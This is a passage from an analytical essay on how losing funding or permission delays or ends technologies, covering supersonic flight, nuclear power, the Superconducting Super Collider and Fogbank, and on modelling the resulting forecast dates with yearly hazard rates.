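For civil supersonic flight, losing permission mattered more than losing funding. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which closed the large domestic market to these aircraft. Engineers already had a theory of how to shape an aircraft to soften the boom, but nobody demonstrated it in flight until 2003. Somebody might well have done so sooner if a legal market had seemed likely.

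The current revival of supersonic flight is a test of both explanations. Aerion, an American company, claimed billions of dollars in orders for a supersonic business jet but closed in 2021 because it could not raise the money to build the jet. Boom Supersonic flew a small demonstrator past the speed of sound in January 2025. President Trump ordered regulators that June to lift the overland ban, and NASA's X-59, designed for a quiet boom, first flew in October. Boom plans an airliner with 60 to 80 seats that would cruise at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde, but has not flown it yet. In December 2025 it raised $300 million, partly by selling a version of its engine as a generator for data centres. If regulators lift the ban and airlines still do not buy the planes, that will be strong evidence against the view that politics stopped supersonic travel.

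### Nuclear fission

Fission is the most disputed of these cases, because the technology worked but became more expensive. In the twentieth century, American utilities ordered more than 200 reactors and cancelled over 100 of them, including every one they ordered after 1973. Supporters of nuclear power often blame the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 and the regulations that followed it. Critics reply that the industry was already in trouble.

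In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the largest set of cost figures, in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a paper from the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power. The figures cover 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. They give overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest to pay. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that the steep rise in American costs was unusual. Costs rose more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

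Two groups of critics replied. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that reactors take years to build and that interest over those years is a large part of the real price. They also pointed out that the figures for South Korea, the only country where costs fell in the modern era, came from its national utility without an independent audit. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, reported that more than 97 percent of the nuclear projects in their sample went over budget. The average overrun was 117 percent, compared with 71 percent for dams and 1 percent for solar plants.

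The two sides were partly measuring different things. An overrun compares a plant's final cost with its own estimate, while a trend compares one plant's final cost with the next one's. If the estimates were always too low, every plant could run over budget while costs stayed level. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, accuse their critics of confusing the two. They are right about that, but the critics are right to include interest, since investors have to pay it too.

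#### What stopped American orders

The loss of support began before the accident at Three Mile Island. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before it. Electricity demand had grown about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, which doubles it in ten years, and then slowed to between 2 and 3 percent. At 2.5 percent, demand rises only 28 percent in ten years. Utilities had ordered nuclear plants to meet growth that did not occur, and they postponed or cancelled coal plants as well. High interest rates also made long projects especially expensive.

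Regulation clearly raised the cost of the plants that utilities did finish. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus describes two jumps in cost. After a 1971 court ruling required full environmental reviews, licensing stopped for two years, and later reactors cost about 25 percent more and took over two years longer. Reactors still under construction at the time of Three Mile Island had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. The policy scholar Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, adds that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

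The 2.8 figure probably overstates the effect of the accident. Slow and troubled projects are more likely to be unfinished on any given date, so the reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island would have included many of the worst ones anyway. Lovering and her co-authors also point to St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which its owner built in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt, finishing after the accident. Good management could evidently offset some of the effect of the new rules.

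More fundamentally, people disagree about what counts as a technical problem. Ted Nordhaus says the EPR, the newest French reactor design, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per unit of capacity as any earlier commercial reactor. He blames excessive regulation, while others think the extra material is needed to make a dangerous technology acceptably safe. Engineering data cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much risk the public should accept. The forecast is the same either way, since a technology that the public permits only on expensive terms will spread slowly.

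#### Countries that kept building

In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that France's costs at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s, even though it kept building reactors for decades with one state utility and a few standard designs. American costs rose about tenfold over the same period, while China's halved by the early 2000s and have since stayed roughly level. Liu and colleagues credit China's lower costs to domestic production of parts that had been expensive to import, together with stable rules, cheap state loans and a growing electricity market. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor within six years, while French and American builders need roughly twice as long. Independent auditors have checked few of the Chinese or South Korean cost figures, so the exact savings are uncertain, but construction times are easier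 to observe.

Steady support therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for nuclear costs to fall. The United States has also tried restoring support, using federal loan guarantees and tax credits to help Georgia's main utility build two reactors at Vogtle. They came into service in 2023 and 2024 at a total cost of about $35 billion. Pielke cites a government study that attributes the overruns partly to workers' inexperience after 30 years without construction. The second reactor cost less than the first. This is modest evidence that the gap in construction caused some of the high cost, though two reactors are too few to show how far costs would fall over a longer series.

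### One budget cut, many technologies

The best check on these cases is a cut that hit many technologies at once for reasons unrelated to their technical progress. The cuts to American energy research after 1978 come close. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* puts the government's energy technology budget at about $9.9 billion in 1978 and $1.9 billion in 1998, both in 2020 dollars. Every major category suffered a large cut. If federal funding had determined progress, most of these technologies should have stalled at about the same time.

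| Technology | What happened after the cuts | Who else paid |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Costs kept falling | Japan, then Germany |
| Wind turbines | Costs fell and turbines grew | Denmark, and buyers using Californian tax credits |
| Shale gas | Became commercial in the late 1990s | Mitchell Energy, a Texas gas company, with help from a tax credit |
| Liquid fuel from coal | Largely stopped in the United States | South Africa, which feared an oil embargo |
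| Breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use | Congress cancelled the main American project in 1983 | France and Japan, whose large plants ran badly and later closed |
| Magnetic fusion | Slowed | Europe and Japan, on limited budgets |

The outcomes differed far more than the cuts in support did. Solar, wind and shale gas had other funders who wanted the product, and they kept improving. Breeder reactors also had other funders, but the French and Japanese plants had expensive technical problems, so the American cancellation probably explains little of the technology's failure. Making liquid fuel from coal worked in South Africa, but the fuel cost too much to compete with cheap oil.

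The comparison has weaknesses. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, which reduced demand for every alternative to oil while research funding was shrinking. The 1978 budget was also a crisis budget, inflated by a few enormous demonstration projects, and ending those did less damage to research than an 80 percent cut suggests. Some of the money may also have done little good. In wind power, American agencies spent heavily on giant turbines that nobody bought, while small Danish firms improved ordinary ones.

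### Which cases people remember

The cases in this debate are skewed towards stalled programmes, which make better stories than trends that continued. When the American government closed its main internet backbone in 1995 and handed traffic over to private networks, the internet kept growing, so people rarely cite the closure as a case of lost support.

In a hypothetical example, 100 technologies lose most of their funding from their main backer, and 30 of them stall. Historians write about all 30, but only about 10 of the 70 that continued with other funding. A reader of these histories would see 30 stalls in 40 cases and conclude that a cut stops progress 75 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent.

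The bias can also run the other way. Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* that technologies people proposed but never built become obscure footnotes, and later writers tend to assume they were never workable. The record then makes technology look harder to stop than it is. Both biases can be present at once because people forget ideas that lost support before there was anything to see, but remember established programmes that lost support in public.

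Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) is the best-known attempt to recover the forgotten cases. Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that she guesses had large economic value but that societies slowed or refused over safety or ethics. They include human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power and fracking. One of her medical examples is a vaccine for strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of penicillin mould in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

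Her group, AI Impacts, then looked more closely at three cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI's own funding collapses are on a longer list of cases it has yet to investigate. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the group's main reason for doubt, which is that the benefits to society were huge but it is unclear whether any company or government could have collected them. Ignoring something it could never charge for is normal for a company and doesn't show restraint the way turning down a profit would.

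The collection therefore shows that societies sometimes refuse valuable technologies, but not how often, because it leaves out cases where people objected and the technology went ahead. Some entries are refusals by a few countries that had little effect on the world trend. Several European governments banned fracking, for example, while American output soared. Other entries may be technical failures. Maas's own survey, which by his count has about 160 candidate cases, many still in need of checking, includes the electric cars of the early 1900s. He attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. But the electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range, and they came back only after phone and laptop makers had paid for a better battery.

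A fairer sample would start from a list drawn up before the results were known. Old budgets are suitable because they include every project, not just the memorable ones. A researcher could take each line of the Department of Energy's 1978 budget, record how deeply Congress cut it, and trace how the technology developed over the next twenty years. The six technologies in the table above don't meet that standard, because they are the ones whose histories are easy to find.

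## Whether an interruption delays a technology or ends it

Machine translation came back after its funding collapsed in 1966, while supersonic airliners have not yet returned. Long-run forecasters have to judge whether a loss of support will delay a technology or end it. According to the best-known argument on the subject, nearly every interruption is a delay.

### The technological completion conjecture

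In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics and the materials available, however hard it is to build.

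Bostrom thinks funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does, as long as research in general continues. Researchers may reach a neglected capability indirectly, through some other technology, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

By rough arithmetic, the second process could take decades. If a project costs ten times what anyone will pay for it, and progress in other fields lowers its cost by 3 percent a year, it becomes affordable after ln(10)/0.03, or about 77 years. If budgets also grow 2 percent a year, the wait is about 46 years. But if no other field produces what the project needs, its cost may not fall at all.

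The condition concerns research as a whole, so it can still hold when support for one technology is withdrawn. A forecaster can therefore accept what the earlier sections say about Apollo and fusion and still accept the conjecture. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that even endless effort would not reach it, or people might be able to develop a capability and never do so. The second possibility is hard to settle with evidence, since a defender can always answer that more time is needed. Bostrom allows that someone might find the conjecture plausible and still look for exceptions.

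The conjecture is about whether people obtain a capability, and Bostrom points out that obtaining one does not mean using it. NASA could land people on the Moon in 1969, but nobody has built a base there. The conjecture also leaves open whether people keep a capability once they have it.

### A rival with a tunnel and a team

An interruption ends soonest when someone else takes over the work. The Superconducting Super Collider was an American proton accelerator planned for a tunnel more than 50 miles around near Dallas. Its main purpose was to find the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Physicists designed it for collisions of 40 TeV (trillion electronvolts), about 20 times the energy of any earlier machine. AIP's *The Life of the LHC and the Death of the SSC* records that Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after spending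 $2 billion, when its estimated total cost had passed $10 billion.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning a smaller machine than the American Super Collider, the 14 TeV Large Hadron Collider. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* notes that the American vote to cancel the Super Collider left CERN's machine as the only candidate for a new collider of its kind. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1996, and construction ended in 2008. In 2012 physicists found the Higgs boson with the collider running at about half its planned energy.

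The vote to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson only briefly. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) suggests that Peter Higgs might have had his Nobel Prize a few years earlier if the project had gone to plan. But nobody has yet produced collisions at 40 TeV, the energy planned for the American collider. The European machine has reached 13.6 TeV, and CERN's plans put a much more powerful proton collider in the 2070s, so the vote delayed that milestone by perhaps seventy years.

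The cost of the European project also rose, from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, in an excerpt from their history *Tunnel Visions*, explain why it survived. CERN already had a tunnel and an experienced team. A council of member states settles such problems, usually by consensus, so the project did not face a yearly vote on whether to continue. CERN had also secured money from non-member countries before going ahead, including $531 million from the United States, which had cancelled its own collider.

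Riordan and colleagues think a 20 TeV American collider, or an extension of the existing Fermilab near Chicago, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson long ago. They admit that this is easier to see in hindsight. When physicists settled on 40 TeV in the 1980s, few expected the particle to be as light as it is, and the larger machine could have found a much heavier one.

When one country stops work on a technology, a rival programme elsewhere shortens the interruption for the world, but not for the country that withdrew. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) dates the end of more than four decades of American leadership in high-energy physics to the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider. Rivals are most likely where many people want the same result, which is why important inventions so often have several independent inventors. Magnetic fusion also had rival programmes,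 but none had the money to carry out the work on the American timetable.

### Skills that fade

A long gap also destroys some of the experience the next attempt would need. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard measured this loss using Lockheed's records of the labour used to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. Labour per aircraft fell at first, as the experience curve predicts, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s. Benkard estimated that the company's accumulated experience faded by about 4 percent a month, or 39 percent a year, as workers left or lost practice.

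The experience formula can include forgetting by replacing cumulative production with a stock that loses 4 percent each month and gains that month's output. If output stays level, the stock settles at 25 months' worth of production and cost stops falling. If production stops, the stock shrinks and cost rises. With the usual 20 percent saving per doubling, the first aircraft after a one-year gap would cost about 17 percent more than before, and after a five-year gap about 2.2 times as much. The five-year figure extends Benkard's estimate well beyond the conditions he studied.

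How much an industry forgets depends on where its knowledge is kept. A factory that has built its lessons into its procedures, like the car plant Clancy describes, can replace its workers and lose little knowledge, but skills that only individual workers have are lost when they leave. A forecaster can therefore ask whether an industry's methods exist in drawings, software and machines, or mainly in the habits of a few hundred people.

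The best-documented case of relearning is Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried on American submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and needed it again when it decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, gives three reasons why Fogbank was difficult to make again. The weapons agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and the factory was gone except for a small pilot plant. The agency had already learned from an earlier refurbishment that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

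The agency allowed two years to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 problems emerged in the finished batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008. According to the Los Alamos account quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the original staff were unavailable and engineers rebuilt the process from historical records. They eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records would have left it out.

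Observers disagree about how much of the trouble came from lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns to reduce nuclear arsenals, thinks the audit shows bad management and offers little evidence about expertise. The auditors did find that the late opening of the factory matched the one-year delay almost exactly. But the agency needed a new factory and two years of practice only because it had not maintained its old capability, so bad management and lost knowledge both seem partly responsible.

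The damage was also limited. The overrun came to $69 million, including $22 million for fixing Fogbank itself, while the agency spent about $2.1 billion on refurbishing warheads between 2003 and 2008. In a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said the new material was at least as good as the original. Lost knowledge delayed the material by about a year beyond the plan, or by eight years counting from the decision to resume production, even though the government was rich and badly wanted it. A company trying to revive supersonic airliners has to relearn just as much, and its investors can leave at any time.

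Progress in another field, computer modelling, also helped here, much as Bostrom would expect. In 2000 the agency considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea partly because computer models could not show convincingly that it would behave like Fogbank. By 2007 the models were good enough for the agency to start a $23 million programme to develop a substitute. If the original process had stayed lost, the weapon would probably have gone ahead with a different material.

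### A ban that holds everywhere

Lost skills make it more expensive to resume work on a technology, whereas a ban can prevent anyone from trying. Bostrom considers whether humanity might decide to stop technological development at some level, and raises three difficulties: enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, the decision would have to bind every country and underground group, and it would have to remain in force even over tens of thousands of years.

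Many past bans met none of these conditions. In the seventeenth century Japan's rulers restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops, and production dwindled, though historians dispute by how much. The policy lasted only as long as Japan could keep foreigners out. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country quickly began buying and making modern weapons. Global agreement isn't enough either. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them until the early 1990s.

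A ban on a technology is very unlikely to last 1,000 years. To have an even chance of doing so, its chance of failing in any one year must stay below about 0.07 percent, or one in 1,400. If 20 countries could each break it independently, each country's chance of doing so must stay below about one in 29,000 a year. A much shorter ban can still make an ordinary forecast wrong. The American rule against supersonic flight over land, for example, lasted more than half a century. Proposals to limit AI would also have to cover every capable country, but for a much shorter period than Bostrom has in mind.

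A fourth difficulty, according to Bostrom, is that a permanent worldwide ban might need something like global surveillance or mind control, which might transform human life as much as the technologies the ban was meant to prevent.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how institutions might become nearly permanent. He argues that constant change in the past doesn't rule this out, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Death, rivals and an inability to control their successors have so far limited rulers, and he thinks advanced AI could remove all three limits.

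In MacAskill's main example, a dominant world power trains an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution. The power gives the system control of the police and military, stores copies in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. Two countries could enforce a treaty similarly. He also thinks a short hold on power could grow into a long one. A government confident of ten years in office could use them to secure another twenty, and those to secure forty.

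Such a system could enforce a ban on some technology for a very long time. It couldn't be the reason advanced AI never arrived, because it needs advanced AI to work. MacAskill also expects very rapid technological change around the time such a system becomes possible, so many important capabilities might exist before anyone could make the rules permanent. Lasting institutions would then mostly determine which technologies people use. They could equally commit a society to funding something forever. All this is speculation about systems nobody has built, and MacAskill's historical evidence is mainly that people in power usually try to keep it.

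### Effort that shrinks without stopping

The remaining threat is to research as a whole, which is what Bostrom's condition concerns. Research effort can fall too low to meet that condition without stopping entirely.

In the research equation described earlier, where each advance makes the next one harder, the level of technology depends on the total research effort so far. If effort stays constant forever, that total grows without limit, so technology eventually passes any given level, though progress keeps slowing. If effort shrinks by 1 percent a year forever, all future effort adds up to only 100 years of effort at today's rate. With the earlier figures for chips, that limits all future progress to between 15 and 16 more doublings of density. On the old trend, the industry would have made the same progress in about 31 years.

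MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that something like this could happen. Steady progress may need ever more researchers, and so far their number has grown because the population grew and a larger share of it went into research. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, and birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and many poorer ones. MacAskill worries that if progress nearly stopped as a result, humanity would be stuck with dangerous weapons and without the means to defend against them. He compares this to a climber on a sheer cliff who will tire and fall if she stays where she is.

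He expects stagnation to end eventually, because it takes only one society with a growing population and a commitment to science to restart progress. To illustrate how long that could take, he supposes a 90 percent chance that stagnation lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts 10,000 years, which makes the expected length more than 1,000 years.

Most of that average, 1,000 of the roughly 1,180 years, comes from the 10 percent chance of 10,000 years. If that chance were 1 percent, the average would be about 300 years. The most likely length is two centuries in both cases, and a forecaster choosing a date should give it more weight than the average. The average may be the right number for judging how much stagnation would matter morally, which is how MacAskill uses it.

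Bostrom's paper gives another reason to doubt that an interruption would be long. Every past collapse of a civilisation was local, and other societies carried on from where the failed one stopped. Even after a worldwide collapse, he finds it hard to think of a plausible way humanity could survive but never be able to rebuild. MacAskill is a little more worried, because burning the easily reached coal today would leave less for anyone trying to industrialise again.

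By contrast, J. N. Nielsen's *The Technological Indispensability Hypothesis* (2020) suggests that successful civilisations avoid stagnation by exploiting a series of key technologies, such as the steam engine, at a moment of opportunity. If that is right, a society that misses the moment might not get another. The hypothesis is difficult to test because the industrial revolution happened only once and then spread.

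Other replies concern MacAskill's wider picture, in which present society is like molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, counts this among the contentious claims the argument rests on. If societies remain changeable, a stagnant one can also change its attitudes to children, immigration or research, which makes a stagnation lasting thousands of years less likely.

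The most important reply is that machines could do the research. MacAskill allowed for this in the book, since AI able to replace researchers would remove the link between progress and population. He later expected such AI much sooner. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by very rapid technological change. Whether a falling population leads to stagnation therefore now depends largely on whether AI progress continues, which depends on whether people keep funding and permitting it.

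### A forecast for 2040 and a forecast for 3000

Bostrom observes that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. We may not know where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but it may be clear that she will have arrived after five hours. Similarly, if engineers are on course to reach some capability in 2035 and support collapses in 2030, it may be hard to predict when the capability will arrive but clear that it eventually will.

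| What follows the collapse | Delay | New date | "By 2040" | "By 3000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival with a similar project takes over | 3 years | 2038 | Right | Right |
| Work resumes after ten years, with eight more to relearn it | 18 years | 2053 | Wrong | Right |
| Nobody pays until costs have fallen tenfold | 77 years | 2112 | Wrong | Right |
| A worldwide ban holds | 1,000 years | 3035 | Wrong | Wrong |

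Forecasting whether a technology will exist by 2040 requires knowing who is funding it, whether a rival is ready to take over, and how quickly the skills would fade if work stopped. Almost no budget vote matters to a forecast that it will exist by 3000. That forecast fails only if the capability is impossible or too hard, if research dwindles nearly everywhere for centuries, or if something blocks the technology in every country for most of a millennium.

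This confidence applies to capabilities. If research continues, people will almost certainly be able to build a permanent Moon base by 3000, since most of the methods already exist. For a base to be built by then, someone must also want it enough to pay for it.

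## Turning the risk of lost support into dates

Forecasters rarely know whether or when support will end, so estimating how long an interruption would last is not enough. One way to handle this uncertainty is to assign a probability to losing support in each year, then work out when the technology would arrive in each case.

### The calculation

The calculation needs four inputs:

- the distance left to the milestone, in doublings of performance or halvings of cost
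- the pace while support lasts
- the hazard rate, which is the chance that payers withdraw support in a given year if they have kept it up until then
- the pace after a withdrawal

Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away. The technology doubles once a year with support and manages a quarter of a doubling a year without it. To keep things simple, payers can withdraw only at the start of a year, and they never return. If they stay for all ten years, the milestone arrives in year 10. If they leave after k years, the remaining 10 − k doublings take four years each, so it arrives in year

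k + 4 × (10 − k) = 40 − 3k

The milestone arrives in year 40 if support ends at the start, and in year 25 if it ends after five years. With a hazard rate of h, the chance that support lasts at least k years is (1 − h)^k, and the chance that it ends after exactly k years is h × (1 − h)^k. These formulas give a probability for every possible date.

| Hazard rate | Chance that support lasts ten years | Median arrival | Mean arrival | Chance of arrival by year 20 |
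|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Year 10 | Year 10 | 100% |
| 2% | 82% | Year 10 | Year 13 | 87% |
| 5% | 60% | Year 10 | Year 17 | 70% |
| 10% | 35% | Year 22 | Year 22 | 48% |
| 20% | 11% | Year 31 | Year 29 | 21% |

At a 5 percent hazard rate, the median is still year 10, the same as with no risk, although the mean is seven years later. The median changes only when the hazard rate passes about 6.7 percent. It is year 13 at 7 percent and gets three years later with each additional percentage point, reaching year 22 at 10 percent. Nobody can estimate a hazard rate to within one percentage point, so a median in this range depends mostly on a guess about the rate.

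Technical delays raise the risk of losing support because the project needs it for longer. If the pace with support turns out to be 0.8 doublings a year, the work takes 12.5 years, and at a 5 percent hazard rate the chance that support lasts long enough falls from 60 to 53 percent. The hazard rate would probably rise as well, since funders tend to lose patience with late projects.

### An early cluster and a long tail

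At a 5 percent hazard rate, the milestone has a 60 percent chance of arriving in year 10 and no chance of arriving in years 11 or 12. The remaining 40 percent is spread thinly over years 13 to 40. In a real forecast, ordinary technical uncertainty would blur these dates, but the early cluster and the long tail would remain. No single number describes such a forecast well. The median doesn't show the long tail, and the mean falls in a period when arrival is unlikely, with about a 7 percent chance that the milestone arrives between years 15 and 19.

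A better summary gives the quartiles, the dates by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 25, 50 and 75 percent likely. At a 5 percent hazard rate, these are years 10, 10 and 25. At 10 percent, they are years 10, 22 and 34.

Forecasts of advanced AI have the same lopsided shape. In *broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, was giving in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, the median was 2030, and the middle 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. That forecast gives a 28 percent chance of such AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later. Ord thinks that almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five.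 People then treat the named year as a deadline and dismiss the forecaster when it passes.

Confusing one summary number with another can also make a forecast appear to change when it has not. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, complains that newspapers compared its old most likely year with its new median, so part of the delay they reported came from switching measures. In the ten-doubling example with a 10 percent hazard rate, the most likely year is year 10 and the median is year 22. A reporter who quoted the first figure one year and the second the next would announce a twelve-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

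The tail of the AI Futures Project's forecast has a cause similar to the one in the example. In a reply to a reader, the group attributed the tail partly to the slower growth it expects in computing power and human labour later on. A milestone that isn't reached while effort is growing fast may take much longer to reach afterwards.

### If support returns, or rises

The example assumes that support never returns, and this matters as much as the hazard rate. If support instead always returns after ten years, the technology gains 2.5 doublings during the gap and then resumes its old pace. The longest possible delay is then 7.5 years, so the milestone arrives no later than the middle of year 18. At a 5 percent hazard rate, the mean falls from year 17 to about year 13. If progress stops completely after a withdrawal and support never returns, the milestone arrives either in year 10 or never,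 and the mean is undefined.

American energy research shows that support can rise and fall within a few years. ITIF's *Federal Energy RD&D* (2018) found that the Energy Department's research budget was still more than 26 percent below its 1978 level after inflation, despite a large recovery from the 1990s. Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 then added a one-time $85 billion for energy innovation. According to Rhodium Group's *Quantifying Federal Investments in Advancing Energy Innovation* (2025), this was more than five times what Congress provided in its annual budgets over the same three years.

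In 2025, many of the Department of Energy's innovation programmes stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* attributes this to staff losses, especially among those who make and manage awards, and reports a partial recovery in 2026. A forecaster who tracked only congressional appropriations would have missed this, because programmes also need staff to spend the money.

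Support could also rise. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance of withdrawal and a 5 percent chance of a permanent surge that doubles the pace, and that only whichever happens first counts. The milestone is then about equally likely to arrive early, on time or late. The mean is still year 15. The two events are equally likely, but their effects do not cancel out because a surge can bring the milestone forward by at most five years, while a withdrawal can delay it by up to thirty.

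### Choosing a hazard rate from similar programmes

The simplest estimate uses a list of comparable programmes. The forecaster divides the number of withdrawals by the total number of years in which a withdrawal could have happened. If 20 programmes received support for a combined 240 years and 12 lost it, the hazard rate is 12 / 240, or 5 percent a year.

The calculation has to include the years of the eight surviving programmes. If the 12 programmes that ended had lasted eight years each, leaving out the survivors would give an annual rate of 12 / 96, or 12.5 percent, which is too high. Taking the list from an old budget avoids a similar bias, because it includes programmes that have since been forgotten.

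A programme that has never lost support may still lose it. One with a 9.5 percent chance of losing support each year would have a one in twenty chance of lasting thirty years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating such risks by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of opportunities, then dividing the first total by the second. After thirty years without a withdrawal, this gives 1/32, or about 3 percent, for the following year.

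The hazard rate can also change with a programme's age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) analysed American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Over an agency's first fifty years, the risk of termination was highest about five years after its creation. Termination was also less likely when deficits were high and when different parties controlled the branches of government. These results apply only partly to loss of support, because an agency can survive while its main project loses its money, as NASA did after Apollo. Still, they are a reason to give a four-year-old programme a higher rate than a thirty-year-old one, and to raise the rate when one party gains control of the whole government.

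If the yearly risk of losing support changes over time, the chance that support lasts is the product of the chances that it lasts through each year. For example, if the risk is 4 percent for three years, 10 percent for the next three and 3 percent for the last four, the chance that support lasts ten years is 0.96³ × 0.90³ × 0.97⁴, or about 57 percent.

### Checking the rate against past forecast errors

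Past forecast errors provide a separate check. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies. From each possible starting year, they extended the average rate of cost change over the previous five years, which gave more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

They modelled cost as a random walk, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. Later shocks do not necessarily undo earlier ones, so errors build up. In the basic version, the average squared error grows in proportion to

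τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the trend itself. For a forecast 30 years ahead based on 15 years of data, the two terms are 30 and 60, so not knowing the true trend contributes twice as much as all the future shocks. To match the errors they observed, Farmer and Lafond also had to let each shock carry over partly into the following year. Beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower on average than the trend had implied, though they had less data for those horizons.

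They used solar panels as an example and put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 percent. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the trend, a fall of about 10 percent a year, would have brought them to about 25 cents by 2025. The actual price was around 10 cents, so in this case the trend gave too high a forecast.

The same method gives a rough upper limit on the hazard rate. Farmer and Lafond's solar figures imply about a 25 percent chance that ten years of progress will come to half the trend or less. In the ten-doubling example, progress falls that low only if payers withdraw at the start of one of the first four years. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − h)^4, which equals 25 percent when h is about 7 percent. Solar prices had been unusually erratic. For a typical technology improving at the same rate, the chance of getting half the trend or less is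 about 14 percent, which corresponds to a hazard rate just under 4 percent. These are upper limits because the measured errors also have other causes, such as expensive raw materials and engineering problems.

The ceiling applies only to technologies like the 53 in the sample. About three quarters of these were chemicals and metals, which have many industrial customers. The sample also leans towards success because it excludes 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose costs showed no statistically clear improvement. A programme that depends on one yearly vote could easily have a hazard rate above 7 percent, and a list of similar programmes is a better basis for estimating it.

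### When one shock hits several payers

A technology with several funders is safer than one that depends on a single government if the funders make their decisions independently. Suppose three funders each have a 10 percent chance of dropping out in a given year, those that drop out return the next year, and any one of them can keep the work going. If their reasons for dropping out are unrelated, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1 percent, or about 1 percent over ten years.

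Suppose that 3 of each payer's 10 percentage points come from an event that makes all three withdraw at once. Each payer is as reliable as before, but the chance of losing all of them at some point in ten years is now about 27 percent, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared event.

Events that cut several sources of support at once are common, as when cheap oil in the 1980s deprived alternative energy of both funding and customers. A recession can reduce tax revenue, company profits and investors' appetite for risk in the same year. A serious accident can turn regulators, insurers and the public against a technology at the same time. Funders may also depend on each other. If private investors are counting on a government contract, they will probably leave when the government does.

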